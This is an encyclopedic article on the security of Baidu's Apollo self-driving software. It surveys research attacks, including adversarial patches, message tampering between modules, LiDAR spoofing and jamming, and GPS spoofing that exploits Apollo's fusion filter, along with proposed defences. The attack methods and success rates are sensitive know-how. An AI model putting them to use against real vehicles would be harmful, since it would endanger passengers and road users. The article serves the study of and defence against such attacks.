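# Baidu Security and the security of the Apollo self-driving platform

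## Apollo's design and Baidu's early security work, 2017–2020

Apollo is an open-source software platform for self-driving cars. Baidu, the Chinese company best known for its search engine, announced it in April 2017 and released version 1.0 that July. The software reads a car's sensors, estimates the car's position and surroundings, and issues commands to steer, accelerate and brake. Anyone can download the code and run it on a recorded drive without owning a car, which is much of why academic security researchers have attacked it so often. Baidu also operates a commercial robotaxi service, Apollo Go, which runs software that differs from the public code.

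### Why Baidu opened the code, and how much of it

Baidu had worked on self-driving cars since 2013 and opened Apollo to outside developers for commercial reasons. Fortune (2017) reported that it hoped they would speed up the work and help it compete with Tesla and Google's Waymo. Baidu also set up a fund of 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) to invest in 100 self-driving projects over three years. At the July launch, Baidu (2017) named more than 50 partners, and its president, Qi Lu, called Apollo the "Android" of the industry. AutonomouStuff, an American supplier, had converted two cars in three days with the 1.0 code, and they drove around a short track near the venue.

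Developers could modify some parts of Apollo as source code but could use others only through an API, an interface that lets a program use a component without exposing how it works inside. In January 2018 a Baidu vice-president said that business customers might need paid products, according to Yicai Global (2018). By that July, Intel's *Baidu to Integrate Mobileye's Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model Into Apollo Program* listed "open source Project Apollo" and "commercial Apollo Pilot" as separate programs. The robotaxis have since moved to a sixth-generation system built on a model named Apollo ADFM, according to Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot*.

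Apollo's public code overlaps somewhat with the software in Baidu's own cars, or at least it once did. Baidu has released sensor recordings from its test cars running Apollo in real traffic, and researchers use them. But only Baidu knows how much of the public code remains in its robotaxis, so a flaw in that code is little more than a reason to ask whether the robotaxis share it.

### From a laser pulse to the brakes

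Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead. The car's LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing laser pulses that reflect off objects, including the van. A driver module, the program that handles one sensor device, turns the reflections into a point cloud, which is the set of 3D points from one scan. The module also corrects the points for the car's movement during the scan.

The point cloud then goes to perception, the part of the software that detects and tracks objects around the car. Baidu Apollo's *Apollo 2.0 Software Architecture* describes this module and the ones that follow. Perception uses the point cloud and camera images to publish a list of obstacles, which should now include the van. According to Baidu Apollo's *Apollo 3.0 Software Architecture*, version 3.0 merges LiDAR, radar and camera readings, which arrive at different rates (every 10 milliseconds for radar, every 100 for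 LiDAR). Combining readings from several sensors into one estimate is called multi-sensor fusion.

Localization estimates the car's position in one of two modes. One relies on RTK, a form of satellite positioning that a fixed ground station corrects to within centimetres. The other combines data from GPS, LiDAR and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation.

The prediction module estimates where each obstacle will move next. The van will presumably stay where it is. The planning module combines these predictions with the route, the traffic lights, and the car's position and state to compute a trajectory, a path with times attached. The control module converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. Finally, the CanBus module sends these commands to the car's hardware over the CAN bus, the internal network that links a vehicle's electronic units.

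Planning receives information about the van only through this chain. It does not subscribe to perception's obstacle list, because prediction's output already contains the obstacles. If perception misses the van, or localization places the car one lane to the left of its true position, the car can hit the van even if all the later modules work correctly. Traffic light detection also depends on localization, because the software uses the car's position and a detailed map to determine when and where to search the camera image for a light.

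Version 3.0 added a safeguard against breakdowns. A module named Monitor watches for failed software or hardware, and if it finds a failure, another module, Guardian, blocks the control commands and stops the car. Guardian stops the car slowly if the ultrasonic sensors work and detect nothing in the way, and brakes hard if they do not respond. A sensor that reports a false object at the normal rate has not broken down, and nothing in Baidu Apollo's description suggests that Monitor would react to it.

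### What Baidu announced and what it released

Baidu's company-wide security division, Baidu Security, had 1,200 employees in 2018, according to Synced's interview *Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security* (2018). Zhang oversaw the division, and Jie Ma was its general manager. The self-driving business had its own security staff, including Yun Peng, who joined Baidu in 2014 and whose team protected the company's 2017 self-driving demonstration on a Beijing ring road. KrASIA reports that Yun's security system later became part of the open-source Apollo platform, but does not name the code.

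Baidu's security research was based in X-Lab, a laboratory headed by Tao Wei. Wei had been an associate professor at Peking University, according to HITB GSEC's *Dr. Tao Wei Chief Security Scientist, Baidu*. Much of what he promoted was general-purpose security software, such as a version of Linux designed to avoid memory errors, which InfoconDB's *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao* lists among Baidu's open-source projects. X-Lab also had an AI security team led by Liu Yan, who goes by Dou Goodman. According to InfoconDB's *Liu Yan (Dou Goodman)*, Liu started AdvBox, a public toolbox for AI security research.

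Security became part of the Apollo platform with version 2.0, in January 2018. Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Apollo 2.0 as Open to US Developers* (2018) reported that the release "opens security services for the first time". The best evidence that a security component shipped is Baidu Apollo's manual *Apollo Secure Upgrade SDK*, which describes a kit that protects software updates on their way to the car.

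Without the kit, a device requests an update, receives an address and installs whatever it downloads from there. With the kit, the server first encrypts and signs the package and generates a package token. The device sends its own token with its request, and the server uses both tokens to create an authorization token for that device. The device must verify the package against this authorization token before unpacking and installing it. If the kit works as documented, an attacker who taps the connection or breaks into the storage server cannot get the device to install altered software. Replaying an old server response should also fail. Anyone building a car on Apollo still has to create the certificates and integrate the kit, and the kit does not affect what the software does once installed.

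The remaining sources are mostly sales material. Two undated product pages, Baidu Apollo's *Voice & Semantics* and Baidu Apollo's *Face recognition*, list security products alongside fatigue detection and payment by face. The security products include an intrusion detection system, a firewall between the car's internal network and the internet, an update kit and an encrypted "black box" for driving data, all sensible for a connected car. The intrusion detection system guards infotainment and telematics (the car's data link to the outside), and one of its functions looks for threatening commands on the CAN bus. None of the listed features checks point clouds or camera images for signs of tampering.

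In April 2018, alongside Apollo 2.5, Baidu announced an Apollo Automotive Cybersecurity Lab. Its stated remit covered in-vehicle systems, the CAN bus, sensors and fake signals. Baidu had therefore publicly named the threat of spoofing, in which a sensor accepts false signals as real, before most of the academic attacks on Apollo appeared. It is much less clear what the lab went on to produce, and there is no manual or code for its work as there is for the update kit.

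Baidu's executives made larger claims. Zhang told Synced that "more than 50 percent of Apollo's code is related to security", and that outside hackers had attacked the open code and shared defences for it. That percentage is hard to believe for a driving system. About two months earlier, Li Zhenyu, who ran the self-driving business, had told Yicai Global that about half of the code added that year was "safety related", which is much more plausible. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Zhang's figure may well be a version of Li's with the word translated as "security" instead of "safety".

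### The Black Hat talk

X-Lab's best-known work on self-driving from this period is *Perception Deception* (Zhong and Jia, 2018), a talk presented with Tao Wei and Weilin Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, at the security conference Black Hat Europe in December 2018. The talk was about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Researchers already knew how to produce these by changing the pixels of a digital image, but whether that mattered for cars was in dispute, since an attacker would need access to the video stream between the camera and the computer. The X-Lab team changed the object in front of the camera instead of the video.

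They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used neural network that identifies and locates objects in camera images. The attack was white-box, meaning it relied on access to the model's internals. The video's chapter list on Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, outlines the method. The attacker computes an image patch to place in the scene, either to make the detector report an object that is not there or to make it miss a real one.

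A patch that works on a screen can easily fail when printed. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so the team added a penalty for unprintable colours to the quantity their algorithm minimised. They used another technique during optimisation to make the pattern work from various distances and angles. Finally, they demonstrated that the detector can be deceived "with a careful setup".

In their slides, Zhong, Jia and colleagues stated that the talk did not target any commercial self-driving system. Their target was YOLOv3, not Apollo. The talk was a component-level evaluation, which tests whether one module makes errors. A system-level evaluation tests whether the whole car then behaves dangerously, and a car with LiDAR and radar might brake for an object that its camera has missed. Zhang had played the threat down that summer, telling Synced that adversarial samples "cannot be used for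 large-scale attacks". This is compatible with the talk, since a printed patch only affects the cars that pass it, though it could still endanger the people in them.

### AVGuardian and the messages between modules

*AVGuardian* (2020), by Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues at the University of Michigan and UC Irvine, studies the messages that Apollo's modules send each other. It assumes the attacker is already inside the car, whereas the X-Lab team assumed an attacker outside it.

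Apollo's modules ran as separate programs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that carries messages between them. A module publishes messages on a topic, and any module that subscribes to the topic receives them. Existing security extensions for ROS grant permission for whole messages, but one message can hold dozens of fields, and many modules need only a few. Hong and colleagues call this excess permission "overprivilege". An overprivileged subscriber receives fields it never uses, and an overprivileged publisher has permission to change fields that it only copies from an earlier message into its own.

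They wrote a tool that traces every field through the source code, and ran it on Apollo 5.0, about 400,000 lines. Of the 749 fields that modules subscribed to, it flagged 520 as unused. Of the 203 published fields, it flagged 61 as merely copied. Where the code could take several paths, the tool counts a field as used if any path uses it, because a defence that withheld a field some module needed could itself disable the car. The team checked the results against test runs and by manual inspection, and found no wrongly flagged fields. They also found the same pattern in Autoware, another open-source driving system.

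Most of the 581 cases are probably harmless. The team picked out nine with serious implications for security or privacy and built three attacks:

- **Moving an obstacle.** A program in the satellite-positioning driver copies the car's position into a message that perception uses to place obstacles in the world. The calculation is *y = Ax + b*, where *A* comes from the car's rotation and *b* from its position, so anything added to *b* shifts every obstacle by the same amount. The team added 15 to one coordinate and subtracted 2 from another, and a vehicle directly ahead appeared to be farther off and in another lane.
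- **Removing all obstacles.** The LiDAR driver copies the height and width of the point cloud from one message to the next. Perception uses these two numbers to determine how many points to read. With the height at zero it reads none, and detects nothing.
- **Stealing the vehicle's identity.** One message carries the vehicle identification number, which no subscribing module uses. A compromised positioning driver can simply read it, and a thief could use it to look up the owner or to register a stolen car.

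For the two attacks on obstacles, the researchers fed false messages to Apollo's perception module along with a recording from a Baidu test drive in Sunnyvale, California, and replayed the results in Apollo's own simulator. They kept the false messages up for five seconds because the prediction module keeps reporting a known obstacle for that long after the perception module stops detecting it. The simulated car braked in time when there was no attack, but crashed under either one. The tests therefore showed effects on the car's behaviour as well as on a single module, but only in simulation.

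All of this assumes that the attacker fully controls one module. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may look too strong, but defend it by noting that hackers have repeatedly broken into ordinary cars through Bluetooth, cellular and similar devices. They also point to Apollo's public change history, which shows that developers had fixed out-of-bounds array accesses and uninitialised variables in the drivers at issue. This evidence makes a break-in plausible, but the team did not demonstrate a route into a driver. An attacker who had one could also do plenty of damage without any surplus permissions.

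The remedy is to grant permissions field by field inside the messaging layer, so nobody has to rewrite the modules. Before a message leaves its publisher, the system blanks every field that the receiving module does not use. For copied fields, the module that produced the value attaches a digital signature and a timestamp. The final recipient checks both and fetches a fresh value from that module if the copy was changed on the way or is too old. In tests on a server, the average time from a position update to a control command rose from 110 to 118 milliseconds, with a worst case of 138. The researchers judged this acceptable because the order of messages did not change.

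Hong and colleagues reported the attacks privately to the Apollo team, a practice known as responsible disclosure, which gives a company the chance to act on a weakness. The developers confirmed that the findings were valid under the paper's assumptions. They attributed the surplus permissions to Apollo's openness, saying they wanted a single, liberal message format so that outsiders could contribute easily. They also said that a systematic way to find and prevent such problems would be highly beneficial. Hong and colleagues do not report a fix.

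AVGuardian's designers acknowledge that even full adoption would leave a large gap. The scheme cannot tell true values from false ones in the fields a module has to write. The LiDAR driver, for example, must publish the sensor's points. If someone takes over the driver or aims a laser at the sensor, those points can be wrong and every permission check will still pass.

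## Fake obstacles made with laser light, 2019 onward

An attacker at the roadside can add false points to a LiDAR's output without breaking into the car. While the sensor waits for the echo of its own pulse, a second laser can supply a false echo, whose timing determines how far away the false point appears. By 2017 researchers could create a handful of these points and place them even nearer to the car than the attacking laser, but nobody knew whether a self-driving system would then report an obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of this question, and it targeted Apollo with a method named Adv-LiDAR.

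### How Apollo turns points into obstacles

Apollo first uses its detailed map to discard points that lie off the road, a step called region-of-interest filtering. It then divides the area within 60 metres into a flat grid of 512 by 512 cells and assigns each remaining point to the cell it falls in. For each cell it computes eight features: the height of the highest point, the intensity of that point's reflection, the average height, the average intensity, the number of points, whether the cell contains any points, and the cell's direction and distance from the centre.

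A neural network takes these features and produces several values for every cell, including *objectness*, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and *positiveness*, a confidence score for the detection. Apollo keeps only cells with an objectness above 0.5 and links them into clusters. It then drops any cluster whose average positiveness is 0.1 or less, draws a box around the points in each remaining cluster, and tracks the boxes from scan to scan.

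### Why crude fakes failed

In their laboratory, Cao and colleagues attacked a VLP-16, a 16-beam sensor made by Velodyne. Earlier researchers had produced 10 false points in a single row. Cao's team produced about 100, about 60 of them stable, across a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. Because they worked indoors, they merged the false points into a Baidu road recording from Sunnyvale and ran Apollo's perception software on the result.

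The researchers first replayed captured false points unchanged, then tried them at 100 angles around the car. Finally, they generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each, placed 4 to 6 metres away. Apollo did not report a fake obstacle in any of these tests, even though the random patterns had more points than the laser could reliably produce. This is probably because a real car at that distance fills a much wider angle and returns far more points.

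### The attack as an optimization problem

The team therefore looked for an arrangement of false points that the neural network would mistake for an obstacle. They could not put points anywhere they wanted, so they started from patterns captured in the laboratory and allowed three changes: rotating the pattern around the sensor, moving it nearer or farther, and stretching its height.

Let *X* be the original point cloud, *T′* the altered false points, *A* the set of patterns that the laser can produce, Φ the processing that turns points into grid features, and *M* the neural network. The attacker searches for the *T′* in *A* that minimises

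*L*(Φ(*X*) ⊕ Φ(*T′*); *M*)

The symbol ⊕ stands for merging the two grids in the way Apollo would have if all the points had arrived together. Point counts add up, average heights are weighted by those counts, and the greater of two maximum heights wins. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

*L* = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) × *G*

with the sum running over all cells. *G* is a bell-shaped weight centred on the spot where the attacker wants the obstacle. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident that the cells around that spot belong to an obstacle. It uses the same two values that Apollo later compares with its thresholds, so a low loss should also get the fake through the clustering step.

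An optimizer normally follows the slope of the loss downhill, but that worked poorly here. When the team plotted the loss against rotation and distance, it was bumpy at a small scale and nearly flat at a large one. Small steps trapped the optimizer in the nearest dip, and large steps sent it in mostly random directions. The team solved this with global sampling, spreading starting points evenly over the possible rotations and distances and running the optimizer from each.

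### What Apollo did with the fakes

Cao and colleagues tested 300 scans from the 30-second recording and counted an attack as successful when Apollo reported a fake obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. Plain optimization succeeded 18.9% of the time and optimization with sampling 43.3%, averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points. They call this a 2.65-fold improvement, but the ratio of the two averages is about 2.3. With 60 points, the sampling method succeeded about 75% of the time. Apollo classified every successful fake as a vehicle, although the loss function did not specify a type of obstacle.

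The attacks also worked without exact precision. On average, a successful 60-point pattern still worked more than 75% of the time over the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds of driving. When the team applied the same changes to new laser captures, the 60-point attacks succeeded 90% of the time.

In one example, the attackers added only 20 false points, but Apollo reported a vehicle made up of 283 points. The other 263 were real reflections from the ground. Apollo had flattened the scan into a grid, which discarded much of the height information, so it grouped the road surface with the false points above it.

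The team fed the altered scans into Apollo 3.0's replay simulator to see how the car would respond. In the emergency-brake case, a fake obstacle appeared in front of a moving car, which braked from 43 km/h to 0 within a second. Apollo can steer around an obstacle only if it is far enough away (by default, at least 15 metres for a stationary one), and the fake was too close. In the freezing case, the attacker kept the fake in place while the car waited at a red light, and the car stayed still after the light turned green.

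This simulator has no physics engine, so the car moves exactly as Apollo plans. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 1.2 g, more than most cars can manage. The result is good evidence that Apollo would command hard braking, but not of how a real car would stop. The freezing case is easier to believe, since a waiting car only has to stay put and is much easier to hit with a laser.

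### Limits of the 2019 study and its proposed defenses

No laser hit a moving car in any of this work. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show the attack was practical without road tests, because the attacker would have to keep a laser precisely on a small sensor on a passing car. Their laboratory LiDAR had 16 beams, while the one that made Baidu's recording had 64, though they argued that the two share a design principle. The attack was also white-box, meaning that the attacker needs to know the internals of the perception software. Apollo's software is public, but few other companies publish theirs.

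Apollo could defend against the attack by removing ground reflections before building the grid, or by keeping more information about height. Either change would address the 283-point obstacle directly. A sensor could accept light from a narrower angle, though this would somewhat reduce its range and sensitivity. It could also fire at unpredictable moments, so that an attacker cannot time the false echoes, or occasionally hold back a pulse and check whether an "echo" arrives anyway. Cross-checking against cameras and radar would make the attack harder, and developers could retrain the network on examples of it. Cao and colleagues did not test any of these proposed defenses, but others have since tried several of them.

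### An attack that needs no access to the software

A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 lidar points across about 15 degrees. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues asked why a detector would accept 60 points as a car. Real cars return few points when they are far away or mostly hidden behind something else. The team suspected that detectors accept a car with few points anywhere, without checking whether it is far away or hidden.

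Researchers took 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and moved each car's laser points to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. A real car that close, with nothing hiding it, could not look so sparse. All three detectors they tested, including the one in Apollo 5.0, still detected every car, and the confidence scores barely changed.

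This gives an attacker a simple method that requires no knowledge of the software. The attacker copies the points of a partly hidden car, or generates them from a 3D model, and projects them in front of the victim. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors. The team also made 20 fakes with Adv-LiDAR that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them fooled either of the other two detectors.

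According to Sun and colleagues, the 2019 perception tests used the model from Apollo 2.5. Uncontrolled laser patterns failed completely in those tests but worked much better against Apollo 5.0. The newer model may have been weaker, but the team's laser had also improved and could now place up to 200 points.

Most of this testing was digital too. The team used a real laser to make only two finely controlled patterns, of 140 and 47 points, and merged them into the KITTI recordings. These patterns fooled Apollo 5.0 in 87.68% of attempts.

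### Checking whether a car blocks the light

Sun and colleagues followed the earlier suggestion and retrained the two detectors other than Apollo's on fake obstacles. This lowered attack success rates only a little, from 83.6% to 70.1% on one and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other, and made both detectors considerably worse at finding real cars that were hard to see.

Their own defense, CARLO, instead relies on the fact that solid objects block light. A detected vehicle is probably fake if many laser beams have passed through it and hit something behind it, or if much of the space inside its bounding box is visibly empty. Counting the beams is fast, so CARLO does that first and uses the slower empty-space check only for doubtful cases. The checks take about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average.

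CARLO cut the black-box attack's average success rate to 5.5%, and Adv-LiDAR's success rate against Apollo 5.0 from more than 95% to less than 5%. It rarely rejected real cars, and only ones at least 40 metres away. Developers can add it to an existing detector without retraining it.

The team's other defense, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself by adding a view of the scene from the sensor's position, where a partly hidden car appears right beside whatever is hiding it. One network uses this view to score how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the detector receives these scores along with the points. The attacks' average success rate fell to 2.3%, with a slight loss of accuracy on real cars. SVF requires retraining, and the team built it only for the other two detectors, so the 2.3% figure does not apply to Apollo.

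Both defenses assume that a laser cannot fake a complete car. Sun and colleagues estimated that with around 1,500 well-placed points, no software check of this kind could distinguish the fake from a real car. They argued that the self-driving car should brake in that situation.

### Stronger lasers and newer sensors

That assumption failed in 2023, when Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16, across more than 80 degrees (*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*). This is enough to draw a whole car, so on that sensor an attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector, and defenses like CARLO may fail.

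But when Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDAR models, they found that the VLP-16, the sensor used in both earlier studies, was the only one on which an attacker could draw a chosen shape. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, much as Cao and colleagues had proposed. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which marks pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is mostly a side effect.

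The team measured the timing variation of five newer sensors and calculated how it would distort a fake car. Without any variation, the fake fooled the detector from Apollo 6.0 in 88% of cases. With the measured variation, the rate was 1% or less for four of the sensors and 48% for the one with the least variation, an average of 10%. The training data also mattered, since the same type of network trained on a different public dataset was fooled every time with all five sensors.

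Making Apollo detect a fake car therefore depends heavily on the victim having an old sensor, but hiding a real car does not. Sato and colleagues also developed a removal attack, which floods the sensor with rapid pulses and scatters the real points at random, so the attacker does not need to match the sensor's timing. In an outdoor test, it made five real vehicles disappear from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. Apollo's detector was relatively resistant to fake objects but relatively vulnerable to attacks that hide real ones, perhaps because a detector that requires more evidence before reporting a car also misses more cars.

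The team then simulated the removal attack on Apollo 7.0 as it drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, Apollo hit the car in all ten trials with three of the four modelled sensors, but never with the fourth, which used fingerprinting.

### Hitting a moving car

By 2023, other researchers had used an attack called PLA-LiDAR to create fake objects while the attacker and victim drove at similar speeds, according to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024). Attacking a fast car from the roadside is harder. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented a system that does this in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. An infrared camera finds the LiDAR by the light it emits, and a motor keeps the laser aimed at it. On a private, flat, straight road, the researchers attacked a human-driven car at up to 60 km/h,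 from as far as 110 metres away.

The researchers could inject a fake wall of about 1,000 points, but only into an older sensor with a fixed scanning pattern. Removing real points also worked on newer sensors, and an improved version of the attack worked even on those with fingerprinting. With one of the newer sensors and the car at 60 km/h, Apollo 6.0's detector missed a pedestrian in every scan between 40 and 70 metres away. At 20 to 30 metres it missed the pedestrian half the time, but it missed about as often without an attack, so the result at that range is weak evidence that the laser had an effect.

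Sato and colleagues used Autoware instead of Apollo for the full-vehicle test. Driving at 15 km/h, their test vehicle stopped for a fake wall. In the removal attack, it ran into an inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. The danger at higher speeds is a reasonable inference from the separate tests with a human driver.

Researchers still disagree about how practical such attacks are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) says spoofing from outside the sensor is hard to sustain against moving vehicles, and studies malicious code inside the LiDAR instead. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the flooding attack as one of the most effective known and considers existing protections insufficient. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full light signal the sensor receives, because the attack leaves the finished point cloud close to random noise.

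Researchers have also used lasers to attack the car's estimate of its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject changing patterns of false points to mislead software that locates a vehicle by matching successive LiDAR scans. They could detect the attack and reduce the resulting error by comparing the LiDAR's estimate with readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which a laser does not affect.

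## Attacks on sensor fusion, 2019–2025

Most of the attacks so far mislead one sensor. The standard reply is that a self-driving car has several, so unless an attacker can corrupt all of them at once, the software can always rely on one that still works. A laser that floods the LiDAR, for example, has no effect on GPS.

Sensor fusion protects the car only if no single attack can affect all the sensors and the software gives the unaffected sensors enough weight when the readings disagree. Researchers have used Apollo to test both assumptions.

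### How Apollo weighs a GPS reading

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin, so a nearby transmitter with a stronger signal can make a receiver compute a position the attacker chooses. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the FusionRipper attack on Apollo's localization, reports that a basic transmitter costs as little as $223.

Apollo combines GPS with the inertial measurement unit and a LiDAR locator, a program that finds the car's position by matching laser scans to a stored map. It does so with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that maintains an estimate of the car's position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The filter moves the estimate forward 200 times a second using the car's measured acceleration and rotation. Whenever a position arrives from GPS (once a second) or the LiDAR locator (five times a second), the filter shifts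 the estimate part of the way towards it. The real filter uses matrices, but in one dimension the rule is

gain = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

where *P* is the variance of the current estimate and *R* is the variance of the reading. A larger variance means more uncertainty.

As an illustration, suppose *R* is 0.04 and a spoofed GPS reading is 1 metre off. If *P* is 0.01, the gain is 0.2 and the estimate moves 0.2 metres. If *P* is 0.36, the gain is 0.9 and the estimate moves 0.9 metres.

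The filter also checks whether each reading is an outlier. In one dimension, it squares the difference between the reading and the estimate, divides by *P* + *R*, and flags the reading if the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. In the example, the 1-metre offset scores 20 when *P* is 0.01, so a filter that discards outliers would not use it. When *P* is 0.36, the same offset scores 2.5 and passes. Uncertainty in the estimate therefore helps the attacker in two ways, because larger false offsets pass the test and each one moves the estimate further.

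### The take-over effect

Baidu released this part of Apollo only as a compiled program, so Shen and colleagues could not read its equations. Instead, they took a four-minute recording from a Baidu drive in Sunnyvale and searched for the most damaging false GPS positions in each ten-second stretch. They calculated that a sideways error of about 0.9 metres would take a car off a local road, and one of 2.4 metres would put it in the oncoming lane.

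Fusion protects the car most of the time. In 76% of the stretches, even the most damaging inputs could not produce the smaller error, because the LiDAR locator supplied five correct positions between GPS readings and these pulled the estimate back. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres.

But in 14% of the stretches, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. Once the false GPS readings had dragged the estimate far enough from the truth, the outlier test, which is meant to reject bad readings, began to reject the correct LiDAR positions. The filter then ignored the LiDAR and followed the spoofed GPS. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

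The effect mostly appeared when the filter's estimate or the LiDAR locator's output was unusually uncertain. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching cause such periods, and an attacker outside the car can neither see nor control them. FusionRipper therefore works in two stages:

- **Finding a weak period.** From a vehicle behind the target, the attacker applies a constant false offset and watches the target's position in its lane. A confident filter barely reacts. A drift of about 30 centimetres suggests that the filter has become uncertain.
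- **Exploiting it.** The attacker then increases the offset exponentially, which triggers the take-over effect.

The car moves in the opposite direction to the false offset. If the software wrongly calculates that the car is too far to the right, it steers left towards what it computes as the centre of the lane.

The attack is much less effective with only one of its two stages. On the Baidu recording, the constant offset alone drove the car off the road in 14.1% of attempts, and the growing offset alone did so in 10.1%. Together they did so in 98%.

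### How often FusionRipper works

The main evaluation used the Baidu recording and five from the public KAIST Complex Urban dataset, three on local roads and two on highways. The KAIST recordings lacked the map that the LiDAR locator needs, so the team substituted a locator that always gave the true position. They also chose the local drives where the filter's confidence was highest. Both choices should have made the attack harder.

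When the attacker had two minutes, FusionRipper caused the off-road error in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and the wrong-way error in at least 91.3% (the detailed results give 91.1% for one recording). Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

These rates assume the best attack settings for each recording, which differed across all six and which an attacker would not know in advance. When the team chose the settings on four KAIST drives and tested them on the fifth, average success was 84.2% for off-road attacks and 80.7% for wrong-way attacks, which seem the fairer numbers.

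To test the attack's effect on the whole car, the researchers ran Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. They did not attack a real self-driving car, citing the cost and the legal restrictions on GPS spoofing. They also did not show on a road that a following vehicle can track its target precisely enough, but they did model the tracking errors. With three times the expected error, the success rate on the Baidu recording fell to 84.3% for off-road attacks and 74.2% for wrong-way attacks.

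Shen and colleagues discuss several mitigations. A receiver can look for suspicious signal strength or direction, but a more advanced spoofer can evade these checks. Cryptographic authentication would stop forged signals but not replayed ones, and would require changes to satellites and receivers. Better LiDAR positioning would leave fewer weak periods, but nobody knows when it will arrive.

Their most practical suggestion is to check the car's position against camera-based lane detection, which many ordinary cars already have. Apollo 5.5 used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras. The check would have to distinguish an attack from a legitimate lane change and cope with worn markings. Even if it worked perfectly, the car would have no reliable position during an attack and might have to stop in a highway lane.

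### Speed and acceleration

Shen and colleagues had found no significant link between the inertial readings and the take-over effect, but *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) disputed this. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues built their own version of the fusion filter and fed it noise-free data, so that only the car's motion varied. The filter's gain on GPS positions increased with acceleration, and the same false signal caused a larger error. Turning at a steady speed made little difference.

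Apollo's own fusion module responded similarly. Using data from a vehicle driven at constant speeds between 0.5 and 4.5 metres per second, the team found that a given false signal moved Apollo's estimate farther at higher speeds. This suggests a simpler attack, in which the attacker waits until the car is accelerating or cruising fast, then starts the growing offset immediately, without first probing for a weak period.

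On one Baidu dataset, this attack succeeded against Apollo's fusion in 98% of off-road and 92.7% of wrong-way attempts during acceleration, and in 91% and 85% during cruising. On two other datasets, every attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues first searched for the best moment and settings for the attack, then repeated it 100 times at that moment, so these rates are for Apollo at its most vulnerable.

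Their direct comparison with FusionRipper is more informative, because both attacks started at random points and faced added errors:

| Measure | The Ghost Navigator | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road success | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Wrong-way success | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Average time, off-road | 16.6 seconds | 20.2 seconds |
| Average time, wrong-way | 21.8 seconds | 24.5 seconds |

The new attack started only during acceleration or cruising, while FusionRipper could start anywhere on the route. FusionRipper also did worse in the newer study than in its own team's test with tripled errors, possibly in part because the newer study's error model included a delay for the attacker's reaction time.

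Zhang and colleagues also tested a small physical chassis running Apollo 6.0 on a closed road at 1 to 4 metres per second. It struck the kerb during the attacks, which shows that a real vehicle running Apollo's public code will follow false position data off its path at low speed. For legal reasons, the team added the false positions to the GPS data inside the system instead of broadcasting them, so the test does not show that an attacker could deliver the signal over the air. The chassis could not exceed 4.5 metres per second, so the evidence for the claim about high-speed cruising comes from recordings and simulation.

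According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo has used this fusion module in versions 2.0 through 10.0. They suggest flagging disagreements between LiDAR and GPS positions. Monitoring the filter's internal state may be less useful, because a slow attack changes it only gradually.

### Objects with misleading shapes

FusionRipper corrupts one sensor's input and relies on the fusion software to discard another's. Researchers also studied whether a single attack on perception could affect the camera and LiDAR at the same time.

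*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LiDAR-Adv, an attack on LiDAR alone that laid the groundwork for attacks on sensor fusion. Two of the seven authors worked at Baidu Research. The stickers and painted patterns that fool cameras barely change what a LiDAR measures, so the team altered an object's shape instead. They simulated laser beams striking the object, placed the resulting points in a real road scan, and adjusted the object's surface until Apollo's detector missed or misclassified it.

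Apollo's grid made optimization difficult because each laser point counts only towards the cell it falls in. Moving a point slightly usually changes no cell's count, so an optimizer has no useful gradient. LiDAR-Adv replaced this count with a smooth one, in which a point counts partly towards each nearby cell. The team 3D-printed the resulting objects and reported that they consistently misled the detector when scanned from a moving car.

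### MSF-ADV: one shape, two sensors

Much of the same group then attacked sensor fusion. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the fact that an object's shape determines both where laser beams land on it and how it looks in an image. A dented traffic cone can therefore disturb both sensors at once, without the need to synchronise two attacks. Their method, MSF-ADV, searches for dents that make both detectors miss the object.

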